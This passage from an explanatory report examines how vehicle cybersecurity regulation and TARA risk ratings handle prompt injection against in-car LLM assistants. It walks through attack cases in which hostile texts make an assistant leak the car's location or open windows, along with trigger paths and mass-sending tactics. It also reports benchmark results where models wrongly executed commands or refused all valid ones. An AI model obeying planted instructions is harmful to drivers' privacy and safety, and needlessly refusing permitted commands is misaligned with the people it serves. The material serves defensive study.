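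| 11.4 Malicious proprietary messages, normally sent by the maker or a supplier | The misled model issues a window command, which Halden's server sends to the car | M10 | The command really does come from Halden's server |
| 15.1 Innocent victim tricked into enabling an attack | A message persuades the driver to speak the harmful request | M18: define user roles and give least privilege | Partial, because the driver is entitled to make the request |
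| 16.3 Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Ultrasonic or overlapping speech reaches the microphone | M20: security controls on systems with remote access | A microphone is a sensor, but nobody is using remote access |
| 17.1 Corrupted or poorly secured hosted applications | A third-party app in the car passes hostile text to the model | M21: assess, authenticate and protect software; limit risk from third-party software | Good for a bad app, poor for a sound app carrying bad text |
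| 19.2 Unauthorised access to the owner's private information | A planted instruction makes the assistant text the home address to an outsider | M8: system design and access control | The harm fits, but the assistant has permission to read the address |

M10 is the mitigation for all three entries on incoming messages, but it fails in an ordinary case. Suppose Jonas copies a restaurant's address and opening hours from its website into his message, and the copied text includes a planted sentence he has not noticed. The message is authentic because it comes from Jonas's phone, and its integrity is intact because nobody altered it on the way, so it passes the check. If the model obeys the planted sentence and asks for the driver's window to be opened, Halden's server sends the command to the car over a protected link, and the command passes the check too. Dewangan and Msahli's hostile insider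 exploits the same weakness in signed roadside messages.

M10 still stops an attacker from posing as Halden's server or altering the model's replies in transit, and the other defences would be pointless without it.

M18 and M8 come closer. UNECE assigned M18 to the threat of human users being tricked, and its principle is to give each user only the access their role requires. Halden could treat the model as such a user and, for example, withhold the window tool while the model is summarising messages, but the wording of M18 does not require Halden to read "user" that way. M8 is the only one of the five that describes a result, which is that unauthorised people should not be able to reach personal data. If a planted instruction made the assistant send out the home address, Halden could hardly claim to have achieved that result. It could argue that its access control worked as designed, since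 the driver had allowed the assistant to read the address. This is the confused deputy problem again, which ordinary access control does not solve.

### Mitigations and the maker's own tests

Halden's obligations still apply even though the table is a poor fit. Paragraph 7.3.4 requires proportionate mitigations against the risks the manufacturer has identified, including all relevant mitigations from the annex. If a listed mitigation is not relevant or not sufficient, the manufacturer must ensure another appropriate one. M10 is plainly insufficient for Jonas's message, so Halden must add another mitigation, such as a filter, a confirmation step or a block on opening windows at speed. The interpretation document explains that manufacturers may justify alternatives to the annex so that they can adopt new defensive technologies.

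This duty does not require Halden to eliminate the risk, because UNECE defines a mitigation as a measure that reduces risk. According to the interpretation document, a manufacturer may also argue that a negligible risk needs no mitigation.

Halden must also be able to detect attacks and give investigators the data to reconstruct them. The interpretation document allows Halden to do this on its servers as well as in the car, which suits an assistant that runs mostly in the cloud. To reconstruct an injection, an investigator would need the text the model read and the tool calls that followed. Those logs would contain private messages and conversations from the cabin, and the interpretation document notes that privacy law is particularly relevant to this requirement.

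Before approval, paragraph 7.3.6 requires the manufacturer to perform "appropriate and sufficient" testing of whether its security measures work. Suitable evidence includes what the manufacturer tested and why, the method and effort, who did the work, and the result, possibly with pass and fail criteria. Halden might report that it sent the assistant 500 hostile messages and that none opened a window, but it would have chosen the messages, the number and the criterion itself.

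### What the authority checks

The authority, or its technical service, works mainly from documents. It checks that the manufacturer has gathered the necessary information from its suppliers, documented its risks, tests and mitigations, designed suitable measures into the vehicle, and arranged to detect attacks and log data.

The authority must also test a vehicle, but under paragraph 5.1.2 it does so only to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The authority tests a sample and concentrates on risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated high, though it may test others. If Halden has documented a filter for hostile text, the technical service can confirm that the filter is installed and running. Testing whether the filter withstands a determined attacker is mostly left to Halden, though the authority may find Halden's tests insufficient.

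Under the Italian methods, for example, the technical service picks some of the physical tests that the manufacturer or an accredited laboratory has already carried out and has them repeated under its supervision. It chooses the tests based on the risk analysis and earlier results, with particular attention to Annex 5. It does this to check that the mitigations are effective, which is more than paragraph 5.1.2 requires. For the whole vehicle, the schedule allows at most three days for reviewing documents, three for the on-site assessment and two for repeating tests. The team can consist of two people if together they have the required qualifications, and the cyber security expert needs at least 40 hours of special training on the regulation and ISO/SAE 21434. External experts normally assist with the tests.

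If Halden has run no injection tests, the technical service has none to repeat under this procedure. If Halden has run some but rated the risk as low, the technical service will have to weigh repeating them against testing the keyless entry system, the update process and everything else in two days.

Assessors in Italy then score each of the checklist's eight requirements 2, 1 or 0. A vehicle type passes if it averages at least 1.7, has no zeros and gets satisfactory results in the repeated tests. A type that scores 1 on two requirements and 2 on the rest averages 1.75, which is high enough to pass. Halden could therefore score 1 on both its risk assessment and its testing because of the assistant and still obtain the approval.

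Paragraph 5.1.3 requires the authority to refuse approval on grounds including an incomplete risk assessment, particularly one that omits risks from the Annex 5 threats, failure to protect the vehicle against identified risks or to implement proportionate mitigations, and insufficient testing before approval. The authority must also refuse if Halden fails to secure any part of the vehicle that it has set aside for aftermarket apps and data, which would matter if Halden let drivers install extra skills for the assistant.

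### Does the regulation already cover prompt injection?

On one reading, no new rule is necessary. A manufacturer must assess the threats in the annex and any other relevant risk, and must protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies. Prompt injection is a relevant risk for a car whose assistant reads text from outsiders and can act on it. Halden must therefore assess and mitigate prompt injection, and an authority must refuse approval if it finds that Halden has not done so.

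The duty to consider risks beyond the annex is the firmest part of this. The requirements for vehicle types and for the management system both state it, in slightly different words. The refusal clause mentions only risks from the annex, but it gives their omission as one example of an incomplete assessment, so an assessment that omits another relevant risk is also incomplete.

Prompt injection appears to be a relevant risk too, though this takes more arguing. UNECE defines a risk as the potential for a threat to exploit "vulnerabilities of a vehicle" and so harm an organisation or individual. A manufacturer could object that the weakness in Halden's assistant lies in a model in somebody else's data centre, not in the vehicle. That objection is hard to sustain, because the assessment must include interactions with external systems, the threat list begins with back-end servers, and the window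 that opens is part of the car. The definition of cyber security covers threats to the vehicle's functions as well as to its "electrical or electronic components". An attacker who opens a window through a sentence on a web page damages no component but does interfere with a function.

Relevance also depends on the assistant's tools. An assistant that can send messages and control headlamps has obvious potential for harm. A manufacturer could more plausibly rate the risk as negligible if the assistant only answers questions aloud, and the interpretation document accepts such ratings even for threats in the annex. However, an authority has reason to question that rating because Stappen and colleagues' false engine warning attack needs no tool call.

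The duty to mitigate is the weakest part, because it covers only risks that the manufacturer has identified. If Halden overlooks prompt injection, it breaks the rule on exhaustive assessment, but someone at the authority has to notice the omission, and nothing in the annex would lead them to look for it. If Halden does identify the risk, it must mitigate it proportionately. Regulation No. 155 therefore obliges the maker of a car like Halden's to deal with prompt injection, but not to reach any particular degree of resistance.

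### Who sets the level

Suppose Halden reports that hostile messages still open a window in 2% of its tests. One authority might accept this figure because an open window does little harm in most situations, while another might refuse because an attacker can send a hundred messages. Both could defend their decisions because the regulation requires "appropriate", "proportionate" and "sufficient" measures without setting a number. The decision also matters in other countries because the 1958 Agreement, on which the UN regulations rest, provides for reciprocal recognition of approvals. A manufacturer that may apply to several authorities therefore has a reason to prefer the most lenient one.

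UNECE anticipated this problem in paragraph 5.3. Before an authority grants its first approval, and whenever it changes its methods, it must inform the other authorities of its methods and criteria, in enough detail to show the minimum performance level it applies to each requirement. It uploads this information to a shared database called DETA at least 14 days in advance, and the others have 14 days to comment. If the authority cannot take the comments into account and further clarification is needed, GRVA, the UN working party responsible for the regulation, must agree on a common interpretation, which all authorities must then apply. Each approval also goes into the database with its supporting documents so that other countries can study and dispute it.

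This guards against an authority that quietly applies a low standard, but it works less well for a risk that nobody has written about. The Italian checklist follows the eight requirements for vehicle types and has no item on language models, as it was published four months before ChatGPT. Another authority that read it would find nothing on prompt injection to object to. Reviewing individual approvals also takes effort. DETA holds about 153,300 approvals under all regulations, uploaded by 23 authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects and summarises the UN's working papers on vehicle rules. A common level for assistants will probably emerge only after one authority writes its own into its methods, or after two authorities disagree over a particular car.

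China has taken a more prescriptive approach. *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation usually cited as GB 44495-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. Like Regulation No. 155, it contains requirements for the manufacturer's management system and rules for deciding which vehicles count as the same type. It also has a chapter of technical requirements for the vehicle and a chapter on inspection and test methods. In the English translation, the test chapter is more than twice as long as the technical requirements. Two laboratories that follow the same written method should reach similar results, so a manufacturer has less to gain from choosing between them. Buyers can also find out how a car was tested.

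Prescribing specific tests works less well for assistants. A test for a forged message or an open port should stay useful for years. A fixed list of hostile sentences would lose its value as soon as developers trained their models to refuse them, and attackers would write others. The Chinese standard dates from August 2024 and already has an amendment from 2026. The UN regulation's open wording can cover an attack that its drafters had never heard of, but only if each authority does the work of applying it.

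### Approving a part instead of a car

Because the authority approves only the vehicle, Halden cannot buy an assistant that is already approved. Each manufacturer that uses the same model makes its own case to its own authority, and the results may differ.

The UN's cyber security working group spent part of 2026 considering whether Regulation No. 155 should allow approval of individual parts. Under vehicle law, an authority can approve a component independently of any vehicle, or a separate technical unit for use in specified vehicle types. The British delegation initially proposed allowing both. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the group asked the delegation in June to continue with components only, and the delegation presented a new concept on 28 August. The concept divides the regulation into three parts, covering the approval of vehicles, electronic sub-assemblies, and vehicles with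 such a sub-assembly installed. The sub-assembly's maker would need its own management system, risk assessment and mitigations, and would have to report on them after sale.

The British concept of August initially covers only parts that draw power from the vehicle or read data from it through interfaces that are already approved. Halden's assistant also sends commands. A discussion paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) had proposed requiring approval for parts that send data to the vehicle or control it, and a joint risk analysis by the car maker and the installer. A British paper of July had also included devices that control vehicle functions among those needing approval. The August concept leaves such parts for later, so only an assistant that reads data and talks, without controlling functions such as the windows, might one day qualify.

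The concept is also meant for a different situation, in which somebody, such as a fleet operator, adds equipment to a vehicle that already holds an approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Component/STU type approval under UN R155* summarises comments from CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, which proposed that parts needed for a vehicle's original approval should not have separate approvals. CLEPA argued that security depends on how a vehicle's systems interact and that only the vehicle manufacturer sees the whole architecture.

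CLEPA's argument applies with some force to assistants. The same model is nearly harmless in a car where it can only choose music and considerably more dangerous in one where it can switch off the headlamps, so Halden's authority would learn little about Halden's car from an approval of the model alone. But some properties of a provider's model stay the same in every car, such as how often it follows an instruction in a retrieved page when given a standard set of tools. Twenty car makers now have to measure these properties separately or take the provider's word for them. Component approval could provide that evidence once, and the vehicle approval could then cover the tools and the surrounding software. None of the 2026 proposals would allow this, because they cover hardware sub-assemblies, not models in data centres.

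The component concept is still under discussion. On 20 November NTSEL, the Japanese test laboratory, asked whether the part maker or the vehicle maker would have to hold the management-system certificate for an installation. The amendments to Regulation No. 155 that GRVA adopted in September, for a vote in March 2027, deal with other matters. One amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026), grew out of a proposal that the same authority should issue the management-system certificate and the type approval.

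### The UN's draft on artificial intelligence

A separate UN group has been writing a reference document on AI in vehicles. It sent a draft to WP.29 in June 2026, received a one-year extension, and is due to deliver a formal version in June 2027. Going by its title, the *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence in Regulated Automotive Safety Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs) covers only regulated safety systems. It lists risks over the life of an AI system and ways to manage them.

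GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not include conversational assistants among its use cases. It gives high priority to perception, planning and motion control, followed by systems that assess the driver and occupants or monitor the vehicle's components. Cyber security has a lower priority and refers to AI that detects threats, not to attacks on AI. The summary of the latest text in GlobalAutoRegs names generative AI as one of the main technical approaches, but the use cases remain the same. Someone could argue that an assistant that controls the headlamps supports a regulated safety system, but they would have no example to rely on.

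The omission was avoidable. When GRVA began collecting views on AI after 2020, the uses under discussion included infotainment and voice assistance, according to CLEPA's *UN launches series of workshops to set the ground for automotive AI definitions*. Another UN body, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), has since taken up the subject in a draft recommendation, *Framework and Requirements for AI-enabled Vehicle Voice Assistant* (2026). The draft concerns assistants built on large language models and aims to remedy their poor grasp of context, inability to plan complex tasks and lack of personal memory. ITU recommendations are voluntary, so type-approval authorities do not have to apply them.

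Within the UN's vehicle bodies, the cyber security group is responsible for attacks on AI. GRVA decided this in January 2023 after the Canadian expert pointed to the risk from AI-related vulnerabilities, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *French "Grand Défi program"* (2023). The cyber security group's draft terms of reference of June 2026, which run to November 2029, mention software identification, vehicles built in several stages and automated driving, but no specific work on attacks against AI. The AI group's draft refers to Regulations No. 155 and No. 156 for ways of managing risk.

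The simplest remedy would be a new entry in Annex 5, with a mitigation that covers a message's content as well as its origin. Every manufacturer would then have to consider prompt injection, and no authority could treat it as optional. At its meeting on 3 September 2026, the cyber security group invited participants to consider a general refresh of the annex.

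## Rating the risk of open-ended language input

Regulation No. 155 requires Halden to assess the risks to its cars but does not prescribe a method. Car makers generally use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the method in ISO/SAE 21434. TARA rates each threat from 1 to 5, and a low rating can end scrutiny of a threat early, because the technical service concentrates on the risks that the manufacturer has rated high.

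### The steps of a TARA

*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) defines the terms. An asset is an object that has value or contributes to value, such as a stored address or the command that opens a window. The analyst lists the assets and notes which property of each needs protection, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. A damage scenario is a harmful consequence that involves the vehicle and affects a road user. A threat scenario is the potential cause of that damage, such as an outsider reading the stored address. An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that bring about the threat scenario.

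Two ratings follow. For impact, the analyst judges how badly each damage scenario would affect safety, finances, the vehicle's operation and privacy, on a scale of negligible, moderate, major and severe. For attack feasibility, the analyst judges how easily someone could carry out each attack path, from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, ISO/SAE suggest using the most feasible one. A matrix then combines impact and feasibility into the risk value. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces the standard's example:

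| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Finally, the manufacturer decides how to treat each risk. It can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with a countermeasure, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it and record the reasons.

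The ISO/SAE standard covers the electronics in the vehicle. It allows analysts to consider back-end servers, such as the one that runs Halden's language model, but leaves them out of its scope. Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to assess interactions with external systems, so Halden has to trace each attack path from the vehicle to the server and back.

ISO/SAE offer three example methods for rating attack feasibility. The first is based only on where the attacker has to be, so it rates any attack over a network high and any attack that needs physical access very low. The second uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public formula for scoring software flaws. The third, the attack-potential method, adds up points for the effort an attack takes. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), assessors at the certification firm exida, remark in *A pragmatic Approach to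 apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* that the methods would hardly produce the same ratings, though all are in line with the standard. Halden uses the attack-potential method because a rating based on distance alone would put every hostile text message in the same class.

### A text message that gives away the car's location

The asset is the car's current position, and the property to protect is its confidentiality. In the damage scenario, a stranger learns where the driver is and follows them. In the threat scenario, the assistant treats a sentence in a text message as a command and discloses the position.

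The attack path starts when the stranger obtains the driver's number and sends a message containing an instruction to text the car's position to another phone. When the driver later asks what messages have arrived, the model reads the message, gets the position from the navigation system and calls the tool that sends texts. The driver may hear the instruction as the assistant reads the message aloud, but the position may already have been sent by then.

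Halden's analysts rate the privacy impact as major, because the position is exact and the stranger knows whose it is. They rate the safety impact as moderate, since the stranger still has to act on the information, and the other two categories as negligible. ISO/SAE permit analysts to focus on the most critical category, so the overall impact is major. Nassi and colleagues rated the privacy impact of locating a Gemini user as only moderate, but their attack located the user by internet address, which reveals little more than a town or neighbourhood. For a driver hiding from a violent former partner, Halden could reasonably rate the safety impact as severe.

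To rate feasibility, the analysts first consider an attacker who has to work out the attack from scratch. Halden filters incoming messages, so they allow this person three weeks of trial and error in a hired car. They assume an expert, because *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates a path with several steps by the most expertise that any step needs. Anyone can send a text, but working out the wording is difficult. The attacker also has to know something about the assistant's tools, which Halden describes only to its suppliers. They rate the window of opportunity as easy, because a text can arrive at any time but has no effect until the driver asks for messages. A phone and a laptop count as standard equipment.

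The table uses the standard's example points, as listed in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026). The last column rates an attack by someone who finds the working message on the internet and sends it on.

| Factor | Levels and points | First attacker | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 6 | 0 |
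| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | 14, medium | 1, high |
| Risk value at major impact | | 3 | 4 |

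A one-point drop in the first attacker's sum would change the medium rating, because 14 is the lowest sum that earns it. Nassi and colleagues rated the window of opportunity for their own attacks as unlimited because an attacker can send an invitation at any time. If Halden did the same, the sum would drop to 13, feasibility would become high and the risk value would rise to 4. Breier and Hou cite industry criticism that analysts understand this factor in particular very differently. The scale is also uncertain, since Röttgermann and colleagues print a version in which a month counts as 1 point and six months as 4. On that scale the first attacker scores 11, which also makes feasibility high.

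### When anyone can copy the attack

Publishing the message raises the risk value from 3 to 4 although nothing in the car has changed. The increase would have been larger if the analysts had assumed that the first attacker needed four months instead of three weeks. Elapsed time would then have contributed 17 points, giving a sum of 27 and a risk value of 1. A manufacturer could have justified retaining that risk, but the value would still have risen to 4 once somebody posted the message on a forum.

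Breier and Hou found the same pattern in attacks on hardware. One of their examples uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb the check a car's computer makes before accepting new software. This attack scores 27 for the first attacker and 11 for a follower with unlimited access to a unit. Smart card evaluators rate the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate them. Breier and Hou therefore propose rating a hardware attack for the follower from the start, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and attack procedures leak out in that time. They also propose giving no credit for a component's resistance until there is evidence for it. Neither rule is specific to hardware, and Halden could adopt both.

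A published attack sentence may stop working sooner than a published hardware attack, because Halden can add the sentence to the filter the same day, whereas replacing a chip means a recall. However, Nassi and colleagues point out that an attacker can get the same result with many different wordings. If someone copying the attack has some technical skill and needs a few days to find a new wording, the sum is 5, which still rates as high.

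Treating a risk also changes its rating, and the new rating can easily be too optimistic. Nassi and colleagues adapted TARA to Gemini's users with their own scales, adding a sixth factor for how much the victim has to do. They rated ten of their fourteen attacks as high risk or worse. They then assumed defences such as isolation between agents and confirmation by the user, and judged that an attacker would now need a doctorate-level understanding of AI, a cluster of graphics processors, knowledge of how the defences work and several months. On these estimates, the attack that locates the user fell from high risk to low. The average likelihood score was 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack counts as moderately likely, so the risk would be medium if the attacker needed only an ordinary laptop instead of the cluster.

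### Finding attacks nobody has listed

A rating covers only attacks that somebody has thought of, and Stappen and colleagues argue that existing lists of AI threats are a poor guide for finding them. They examined the ten threats to AI agents published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Seven describe methods of attack, two describe consequences, and one mixes both. An entry such as "memory poisoning" tells an engineer how an attacker might get in, but not whether the result would be a loss of privacy, a frightened driver or a bad recommendation, so the engineer cannot check that the analysis is complete.

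Stappen and colleagues' own framework, AgentHeLLM (Agent Hazard Exploration for LLM Assistants), keeps the two questions separate, as TARA does. It starts with possible victims: the people in the car, the people reachable through the driver's accounts, others nearby such as pedestrians, and the companies behind the car. For the people in the car, the framework defines seven categories of asset, inspired by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and ordered by severity for vehicles, and gives examples.

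| Asset | Example of damage |
|---|---|
| Life and bodily health | The assistant falls into a loop and bombards the driver with questions on a motorway |
| Mental and emotional well-being | A false warning of engine failure frightens the driver |
| Privacy and personal data | A rule planted in memory sends out the car's position |
| Knowledge, thought and belief | Manipulated sources lead the assistant to recommend unsafe routes |
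| Material and economic resources | A planted rule runs the heating at full power and drains the battery |
| Reputation and dignity | The assistant announces a psychiatrist's appointment in front of colleagues |
| Social relationships and trust | The assistant asks the driver's family for $10,000 in the driver's name |

A conventional TARA could easily miss the last of these because its damage scenarios must affect a road user, and a relative who transfers the money may be at home. Breier and Hou note that the standard allows an organisation to add impact categories, so Halden could include such harm if it had already identified it.

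To analyse attack paths, Stappen and colleagues draw the system as a graph with two kinds of node. Actors, such as the driver, the assistant or another company's booking agent, process input and produce output. Data sources, such as the message inbox, the contacts or the assistant's memory, only hold information. Actors can read from or write to a data source, start a conversation with another actor, or respond in one that is already open.

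A poison path is the route by which hostile content reaches its target. In the location attack, the stranger writes to the inbox and the assistant reads from it. A trigger path consists of the actions that activate the content, in this case the driver's request to hear new messages. The stranger can wait for that request or prompt it, perhaps by phoning the driver to ask, "Did you get my text?" The call is itself a small attack, with its own route through the graph, meant to make someone act. Stappen and colleagues therefore give a trigger path the same structure as a poison path and nest it inside the poison path.

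Each step of an attack can therefore have up to three parts. The attacker must always move the hostile content forward. Sometimes they must first open a channel. For example, a booking agent can only respond if the assistant has contacted it. Sometimes they must also get the victim to read the planted content. The effort a step requires is the sum of the effort for each part.

The accompanying open-source tool automates the search. An engineer draws the system and marks the attacker and the target. One algorithm looks for the poison path that is easiest for the attacker, and a second finds the shortest chain of triggers whenever a step needs one. The tool outputs a ranked list of attack plans. It can also follow loops, such as an attack that makes the assistant write an instruction into its own memory and read it back in a later conversation.

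Stappen and colleagues offer a method and a tool but report no measured attack rates. The ranking shows which paths exist and how many actions they take, but it treats every connection as equally easy to exploit, so a step through a strong filter counts the same as a step through none. The framework also assumes a fixed set of agents. Stappen and colleagues first describe the tool as handling assistants that check for new messages unprompted, but later list these among its exclusions. Halden could use the tool to fill in the threat scenarios and attack paths of its TARA, but would still have to rate their feasibility itself.

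DefenseWeaver, another tool for automating TARA, has been tested more in practice, though on conventional car components. It uses language models to build attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attack into its steps (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*). In four automotive projects, it found 11 attack paths that penetration testers then confirmed. Nobody has yet reported a similar check of AgentHeLLM's suggestions for an assistant.

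### Easy attacks on a scale built for difficult ones

The attack-potential method comes from a standard for evaluating IT products, and its scales account for the expertise, special tools and months of work an attack may require. An attacker may need none of these to manipulate a language model. Nassi and colleagues assumed an attacker with a laptop, less than a day and no expertise in attacking machine-learning models. One objection is that if ratings are based on a skilled attacker, they will understate the risk of language attacks.

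The best reply is that the method already accounts for unskilled attackers. A layman adds 0 points, and a low sum means high feasibility, which is why the copier scored 1. A wrong rating would be the fault of an analyst who wrote "expert" out of habit. The factors also still distinguish between attacks on an assistant. AudioHijack, which hides commands in altered sound clips, needs an expert (6 points) and the internal parameters of the target model or a closely related one. If those parameters are strictly confidential (11 points), the sum is 17 before any points for time are added.

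This seems right, but the rating can miss real improvements in defence. The band for high feasibility runs from 0 to 13, far wider than the bands for medium and low, so a defence has to raise the copier's sum from 1 to 14 before the rating changes. Suppose a new filter stops nine wordings in ten, and a layman needs an afternoon to find the tenth. The filter is worth having, but elapsed time and expertise both stay at 0, and the risk value stays at 4. Once most language attacks are rated high, their risk values differ only by impact and don't help Halden's engineers choose between two filters.

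### Rating a component that answers differently each time

Stappen and colleagues make a more fundamental objection, that engineers developed TARA for deterministic systems with well-defined interfaces. A conventional lock controller always responds the same way to the same input in the same state, but a language model may ignore a hostile message once and obey it the next time. None of the five factors measures the probability that an attack will succeed.

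However, car makers already rate attacks that work only some of the time. For example, an attacker who disturbs a chip's power supply to make it skip a security check may have to try many times. Breier and Hou account for the repeatability of such a fault through elapsed time, because an unreliable attack takes longer. For a related reason, *Risk Assessment Graphs* uses the word "feasibility" rather than "probability", since the rating does not express a calculable chance. The rating ranks the effort an attack requires, which is possible even when outcomes vary.

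This reply only partly works for the text message. If each reading independently has a 2% chance of success, the stranger needs 35 messages for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Sending them all in one evening adds nothing to elapsed time, although 35 strange texts would alert most drivers. Sending one a day takes five weeks, which puts elapsed time in the band worth 17 points and raises the copier's sum from 1 to 18, a medium rating. The rating now depends on the attacker's patience and discretion. It also assumes that the attacker is targeting a particular driver. Someone who sends the message once to each of 10,000 drivers can expect about 200 positions within a day or so, if all of them have it read out.

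The 2% success rate also applies to only one wording. Another wording might succeed half the time, and the feasibility rating should be based on the best wording that anyone finds, which Halden does not know. Breier and Hou cite related research on machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort.

A manufacturer can still use TARA for an assistant if it decides two things the standard leaves open: how often an attack must succeed to count as working, and how many tries and targets the attacker gets. These choices can change the result. For example, the message that works 2% of the time is a working attack with high feasibility if Halden requires one success in a hundred tries, but it drops out of the assessment if Halden requires one in ten.

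## What testing before approval can show

Halden's TARA needs figures that only tests can supply, such as how often hostile messages succeed and how many tries an attacker needs to find one that works. Regulation No. 155 requires sufficient testing before approval but does not specify what kind. Four kinds of test are common, and passing each one shows something different.

### Four kinds of test

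A conformity test checks a product against a written requirement by a fixed procedure. For example, a tester might send Halden's car a window command with an invalid signature and confirm that the car rejects it. Conventional software will treat the next invalid signature the same way, so an assessor can learn a lot from one careful test. A benchmark scores a system on a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers. In a penetration test, specialists spend an agreed number of days trying to break into a particular product. In adaptive red-teaming, the attackers, who can be people or programs, know which defence they face, watch how the system reacts to each attempt and revise the next one. The result is the share of scenarios in which they succeeded within a stated number of tries.

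| Test | What a pass supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity test | The product has the feature and it works as specified | Whether the feature stops attacks that the specification did not foresee |
| Benchmark | The system reaches a certain level on tasks like those in the set | How it handles other tasks, or inputs that someone designed to defeat it |
| Penetration test | These specialists found no way in during these days | Whether other specialists would, or the same ones with another week |
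| Adaptive red-teaming | Attackers with this knowledge and this many tries broke no more than this share of scenarios | What a stronger attacker or a larger number of tries would achieve |

A failure is easier to interpret. One message that opens a window proves that the weakness exists, whichever test turned it up.

*On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviews 35 studies of language models in mobility and finds only one with even a partial vulnerability assessment. Most of the studies concern traffic and urban mobility, not in-car assistants, but the review suggests that a car maker will find few security tests to copy.

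### A benchmark of vehicle commands

The 202 scenarios of Afroze and colleagues are closer to Halden's product. In 41 of them the model should run the command immediately, and in the other 161 it should choose another response. The first two models in the table ran locally, and the researchers reached the other three over the internet.

| Model | Agreement with the reference answers | Commands wrongly run at once (of 161) | Valid commands refused (of 41) | Commands correctly left to the driver's hands (of 20) |
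|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 | 17 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 | 0 | 16 |

The last column holds cases such as a driver at motorway speed who says "Turn off lane assist". The models did worse on these than on commands that needed only a confirmation. Both Gemini models also refused only 44 of the 57 commands they should have refused, though for most of the other 13 they gave another response that did not run the command.

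Afroze and colleagues also gave the smallest model three different sets of instructions. When the instructions contained only the list of possible responses, the model wrongly ran 3 commands and refused 37 of the 41 valid ones. When they added general advice about vehicle safety, it wrongly ran none but refused all 41 valid commands, which would have included a request for 72 degrees from a driver in a parked car. With the full rules, it wrongly ran 6 commands and refused 17 valid ones. A tester who counted only dangerous actions would have given the best score to the version that refused every valid command, so an assessor needs both counts.

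The researchers corrected some of their reference answers after a pilot run and recommend that future studies use independent annotators. "Agreement" therefore measures how closely a model matches one team's judgement, which Halden's authority might not always share.

The benchmark does not test the voice channel, since the models received correct transcripts and speaker labels. An assistant that mistakes a radio advertisement for the driver could still get a perfect score. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tests more of the steps between speech and vehicle control. The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop microphone, had a speech recognition program transcribe them, and had four language models choose the script that would control the vehicle. Such a test can catch transcription errors. However, the researchers compared the models' choices with those of a simple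 keyword program, which they did not treat as correct, and the commands were driving requests, not attacks.

### What a count of failures supports

Suppose Halden's assistant completed all 161 scenarios without wrongly running a command. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. When p is small, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

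For 161 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/161, or about 1.9%, so an assistant with a perfect result could still wrongly run one such command in 54. The limit is higher for smaller groups of scenarios. All three online models recognised all 16 emergencies in the benchmark, but the exact upper limit on each model's rate of missed emergencies is 17%.

If an authority wanted evidence that the assistant fails no more than once in a million commands, Halden would need three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. Cost might not rule this out. In *CAR-bench*, Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) paid about 11 cents per task to run GPT-5 in a simulated car, and at that price three million tasks would cost about $330,000. Measurement is the harder problem, because another language model played the driver and made 12 errors in 500 runs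 of ordinary tasks. A test rig that errs in 2.4% of its runs cannot measure a failure rate of one in a million unless somebody checks every apparent failure, and it may miss real ones.

Even a failure rate of one in a million commands would produce regular failures in a fleet. If Halden has 500,000 cars on the road and each receives ten commands a day, the assistant handles five million commands and fails about five times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of failure, since choosing the wrong restaurant five times matters less than leaving one car without headlamps.

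Most test results include some failures. GPT-4o wrongly ran 2 of the 161 commands, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.15% to 4.4%. If the true error rate were 0.15%, two or more errors in 161 trials would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 4.4%, two or fewer would be equally rare. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made three errors, with an interval of 0.39% to 5.3%. The intervals overlap almost completely, so Halden has no reason to prefer either model based on these counts.

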